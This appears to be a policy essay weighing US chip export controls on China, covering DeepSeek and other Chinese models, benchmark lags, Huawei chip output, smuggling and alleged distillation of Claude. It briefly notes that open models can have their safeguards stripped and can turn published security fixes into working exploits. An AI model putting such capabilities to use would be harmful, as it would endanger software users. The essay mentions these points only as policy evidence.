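The example also leaves out distillation. If B can train on answers from A's model, it can close some of the gap without more chips. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Allen thought the evidence was "quite strong" because early DeepSeek models often said they were ChatGPT. But a model can also pick up that phrase from ChatGPT answers posted online, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds.

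Above all, the example assumes that extra compute keeps adding useful ability. In Amodei's figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points, so A stays 20 points ahead. But a list of tasks is finite, and eventually B's model will solve all of them too. A's lead then matters only if there are harder tasks worth doing. Even before that, a customer whose work needs only the 40 percent model gains nothing from A's better one.

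Allen argued that this advantage would grow. Once a model exists, serving more users and running longer chains of reasoning takes more compute. According to Heim and Huang, AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 percent of their compute running models for users. They concluded that chip controls are better at limiting a country's whole AI industry than at stopping one training run. They accepted that models would spread anyway, and that the controls would do little to stop a single user from misusing one. But uses such as mass surveillance need many chips, so a shortage could limit them.

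Allen also argued that Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so each GPU it sold in China would have been one fewer for customers elsewhere, mostly in the United States. If he was right, the controls cost Nvidia less than its lost Chinese sales suggest, which bears on Triolo's estimate of the costs. The argument doesn't apply to the American toolmakers, which had no such excess demand in Allen's account.

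Amodei expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would require millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of chips, he wrote, but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. If the controls kept China from getting millions of chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while.

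Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and runs its policy work, made a similar point at a Washington conference in May 2025. He said people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities, but that with "arbitrarily large amounts of compute" it "might become a closer competitor". Triolo quoted the remark in The Cairo Review and answered it only indirectly, with his prediction that domestic supply would ease the pressure on Chinese firms. He didn't dispute that more compute would make DeepSeek stronger, but his prediction implies that China will get the compute anyway, so the outcome depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

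Allen had published figures on China's supply two months before Clark spoke. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than two million AI chip dies from TSMC in Taiwan. Dies are the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips needs two, and about a quarter of the chips failed in assembly, which leaves roughly 750,000 working chips. Each had about 60 percent of an H100's performance for inference, so together they would equal around 450,000 H100s. The largest AI cluster in the world at the time had 200,000.

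These figures help Triolo's case that China could get a lot of compute despite the controls, but they aren't evidence of domestic supply, because TSMC made the dies. When SMIC made the same dies in China, only about 20 percent worked fully. DeepSeek had also tested Huawei's chips and reportedly found them unattractive for training.

### How much supporters expected of the controls

Supporters disagreed about how much the controls could achieve, but they largely agreed on what to do next. Amodei, Lin and Heim, and the Foundation for American Innovation all wanted to stop sales of the H20. The foundation also wanted Congress to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through the cloud.

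Amodei expected the most from the controls, writing that R1 had made them "even more existentially important" and that well-enforced controls were "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". He said he wanted to stop China from gaining military dominance, but that Chinese people should still share in AI's benefits.

Triolo accused Amodei of changing sides. He noted that Amodei had warned in 2017 that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but now wanted to win one. Anthropic's answer is that the United States must win and also make AI safe. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark told a House committee that June that winning was "necessary but not sufficient". But this doesn't address Triolo's worry that racing itself makes safety harder.

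Allen expected much less from the controls than Amodei did. He wrote in the CSIS report that they could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts, and that even very aggressive controls were unlikely to give the United States a lead of more than a year or two. He still thought such a lead was worth having, because American companies might reach AGI first and use it to build a more lasting advantage. Triolo could accept most of Allen's forecast and still reject his policy, because he doubts that a short lead outweighs the controls' drawbacks.

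Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was the least certain. Triolo names her centre as an early source of the idea of using choke points against China. Yet *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip* (Goldman, 2025) reports that she had "mixed feelings" about the controls and called it an "open question" whether they were wise. She opposed repealing them because they had already alerted China to the importance of chips and given companies around the world a reason to avoid American parts, and repeal would not undo that damage.

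Past costs aren't in themselves a reason to keep the controls. Toner's argument works if the costs are mostly in the past and the benefits are still to come, which is roughly what other supporters predicted. But American firms keep losing sales as long as the controls last, so at least some of the costs are still to come too.

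## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

By December 2026, Chinese labs were still close behind American ones, though how close depends on the test. This does not clearly match what either side's argument implied. Triolo and Graylin wrote in January 2025 that large amounts of compute no longer gave the United States a lasting advantage, in which case Chinese models should have stayed level with American ones. Under the timetable given by supporters of the controls, American models should have pulled away once their developers had Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

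### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, so the gap had not "essentially disappeared" by then. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it was released.

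A lag of this size doesn't prove a chip shortage. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon can buy any chip it likes.

Other tests are less favourable to Chinese labs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing office, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after its release in April 2026. V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but it was about eight months behind on a set that CAISI (2026) had fixed in advance, which included unpublished tasks. V4 nearly matched OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, in competition maths. It did much worse than GPT-5.5 on abstract puzzles (46 percent against 79), on rewriting software in another programming language (44 against 78) and on hacking challenges (32 against 71). On CAISI's combined scale, if V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 will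 solve it more than nine times out of ten.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. But it published its method, and there is good reason to trust unpublished tests more, because developers can tune a model for public tests and the answers can end up in its training data. DeepSeek's own technical report, quoted in Gordon (2026), *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, gives a lag of "approximately three to six months".

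Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found a larger gap in some fields than in others. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, its October 2026 comparison of hacking skills, ranked GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as the best open model.

| Chinese model | Test | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | 2 months |
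| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's benchmarks | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's benchmarks | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Barry's index of cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Raschka's general comparison | 3 months |

Triolo's summer 2026 estimate of a two- or three-month gap is therefore at the low end. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July, some people concluded that even this estimate was too high. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* noted that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind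 and more likely six.

On hacking tasks, Mowshowitz was closer to right. The American office and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, asked models to exploit 41 real software flaws. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target program runs, the most serious result. The best American models did so 20 times on average.

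Supporters expected the gap to grow, but the measurements are mixed on whether it did. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page shows it growing slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. But yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that it shrank from nearly 10 months at V3 to between 2 and 3.5 by mid-2026. UK AISI found that the gap in cyber skills also shrank, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 with GLM-5.2. The Foundation for American Innovation's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it could still come true, but two years after V3 there is no clear sign of it.

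### Where the shortage shows

The shortage is easier to see in how many people a Chinese company can serve. When DeepSeek released V4, it said that "the throughput of V4-Pro is currently very limited" because it lacked high-end computing power, according to a translation in China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened*. It expected the limits to ease and prices to fall sharply once Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in the second half of 2026. This is better evidence than the outages of early 2025 because DeepSeek itself blamed a lack of chips. American companies were short of capacity too, and Gordon reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited use.

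DeepSeek is efficient, but its advantage is far smaller than the list prices suggest. It charged $3.48 per million tokens of output for V4, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25 for better models. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model of similar ability that cost $4.50. V4 was cheaper to use on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

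Estimates of training compute also suggest a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3.2, from December 2025, only about a quarter more than the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ it used for V3 a year earlier. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or about 16 times as much as V3.2.

In mid-2025, Triolo claimed that China already had enough compute for at least two more generations of models. This is hard to judge because he didn't define a generation. Chinese labs later trained much larger models. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about four times as many as V3. Triolo was roughly right about training if you count chips that reached China in breach of the rules, but wrong if "enough" includes the compute to serve the models to everyone who wants them.

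### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Triolo expected the controls to make China self-sufficient sooner. DeepSeek's attempts to use Huawei's chips show slow progress. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips after encouragement from the Chinese authorities. The attempt failed because of technical problems, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's for inference. The Economist, in an article excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), gave a similar account of V4 and said that trying Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek and cost it money.

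V4 runs on Ascend chips, but reports conflict on which chips were used to train it. Gordon wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's processors. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), from the think tank CFR, points out that V4's technical report, unlike V3's, doesn't name the training chips. If DeepSeek had trained its most important model on Chinese chips, it would have had every reason to say so. SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, also reported that the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

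In July 2026, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper by a group that included Huawei, described post-training V4 on Huawei's Ascend machines. The group used 1,000 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware. This is real progress because the group adjusted all of the model's parameters. But post-training is usually the smaller job. It accounted for 0.2 percent of the chip-hours used for V3, and all the work that turned V3 into R1 added only about 5 percent more.

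Huawei's AI chip sales have grown much faster than the chips' reputation for training models. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, at least 60 percent more than in 2025, on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a plan to make about 600,000 of Huawei's 910C chips in 2026, double the 2025 figure. Domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* gives a target of around 750,000 for the newer 950 series, whose first chip outperforms Nvidia's H20 but trails the H200.

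These are only targets. If Huawei met both, it would ship more than a million AI chips in a year. Amodei wanted the controls to keep China from getting millions of chips, but at that rate they could at most keep it from getting millions of the best ones.

None of this shows what Huawei would have achieved without the controls. China set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. But Triolo is very likely right that Huawei would have had fewer customers and less money for research without the controls, because Alibaba and Tencent would probably have kept buying from Nvidia.

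The restrictions on chip-making tools have the opposite effect. TrendForce and Domain-b both describe manufacturing capacity as the main limit on Huawei's output. When a factory can't fill its existing orders, more orders add little output in the short run, while better machines would add a lot. The ban on selling chips has therefore probably helped Huawei less than the ban on selling tools has hurt it so far. Triolo's proposal to ease the tool limits would remove much of that obstacle, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking.

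Beijing's choices also affect demand for Nvidia's chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in summer 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips. Loosening the controls at that point did not restore the old demand, though Triolo could fairly answer that Beijing had learned from the controls not to depend on Nvidia.

### How much restricted technology Chinese labs used

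Triolo attributed DeepSeek's success mainly to efficiency, while many American officials attribute it to Nvidia chips and model outputs that Chinese labs were not supposed to have. If efficiency was the main cause, Chinese labs should get more from each unit of compute than the general trend predicts.

There is some evidence that DeepSeek has become more efficient than general progress in AI would explain. In Epoch AI's data, its V3.2 model scored at least as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, with about an eighth of the estimated training compute. At the rates of progress that RAND and Amodei gave, the compute needed would fall by a factor of two or three in nine months. But the compute figures are estimates, and copying from American models could explain part of the difference.

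There is also strong evidence that restricted chips reached China in large numbers. SemiAnalysis, the consultancy that estimated DeepSeek's stock of chips in early 2025, published an estimate for the whole country in December 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) put the power use of restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be some 750,000 Blackwell chips at about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. The true mix would include older chips, so this number is only a rough guide.

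SemiAnalysis also found at least $11 billion of such trade in public statistics for 2026. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but SemiAnalysis concluded from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit that many contained AI chips. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data, and outsiders can't check its private sources. But the trade figures are public and can be used to test Amodei's forecast that smugglers would struggle to hide $10 billion of chips. About that much seems to have got through in a single year. The trade was hard to hide, as he predicted, and shows up in customs records, but he was wrong to think this would be enough to stop it.

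The case against DeepSeek in particular is weaker. US officials have said that it trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells, according to CFR. Nvidia called earlier reports of such smuggling "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. The public evidence for the accusation consists of the officials' statements and DeepSeek's silence about its chips.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of its Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 of the exchanges, or about 1 percent, to DeepSeek. That is still a useful amount of data, given that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 samples. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in general,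 and China's foreign ministry called it "groundless".

Supporters of the controls can rightly argue that if Chinese labs needed American chips and the outputs of American models to stay close to American labs, good Chinese models don't show that compute has stopped mattering. But Triolo was judging the controls as Washington runs them, and controls that let through $11 billion of hardware in a year are leaky. Chip controls also do nothing to stop distillation.

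### What a few months' delay is worth

The US government has also changed its position on whether the delay is worth the cost. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would license the chip, and in August it agreed to do so for 15 percent of the revenue. By December, Trump was ready to allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share.

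By contrast, the November 2026 rule tightened controls. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published that December, it restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, requires licences for five countries where the risk of diversion is high, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

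Whether the controls have worked depends heavily on what they were for. If the aim was to stop China from building leading models, one good Chinese model is enough to show failure, and there are now several. Triolo won that argument. If the aim was to slow China down, the right comparison is with how far Chinese labs would have got with all the chips they wanted. Nobody can observe that, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect:

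lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Rhodium Group expects that, without stricter enforcement, the United States will have six or seven times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027. If leading labs increase their training compute fourfold a year, and better algorithms multiply its effect by 2.8 each year (RAND's figure), effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. At that rate, a sixfold gap is a lag of roughly nine months, and doubling the gap to twelvefold would add only three or four months.

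The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good methods and that neither copies the other's models, so it probably overstates the lag. But it explains how supporters can point to a huge gap in chips while Triolo points to a small gap in models, and it fits Allen's forecast of a year or two at most.

Rhodium Group's projections suggest that the long-term effect depends as much on Chinese factories as on American policy. They show how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms:

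| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a bigger lead in every column. But Triolo argues that pressure makes Chinese production grow faster. If strict enforcement turned slow growth into fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the looser policy with slow growth, and the United States would have had a larger lead for only a few years.

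A lead of a few months can still be useful. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Anyone can download an open model like this one and remove its safeguards. While open models lag, software companies have time to find and fix flaws with stronger tools than most attackers have. The controls can account for only part of that time, since open models from American companies also lag.

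The larger dispute is about AI that builds its own successors. Rhodium Group says AI cannot yet do this fully automatically but may be close. Anthropic and its allies think the first to develop such AI could gain a decisive lead. If so, a few months' head start might be worth almost any commercial cost. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, treats it as one more step in ordinary progress. In that case, China would get there a few months later, and the United States would have given up sales and provoked retaliation for little. Measuring today's models cannot settle who is right.
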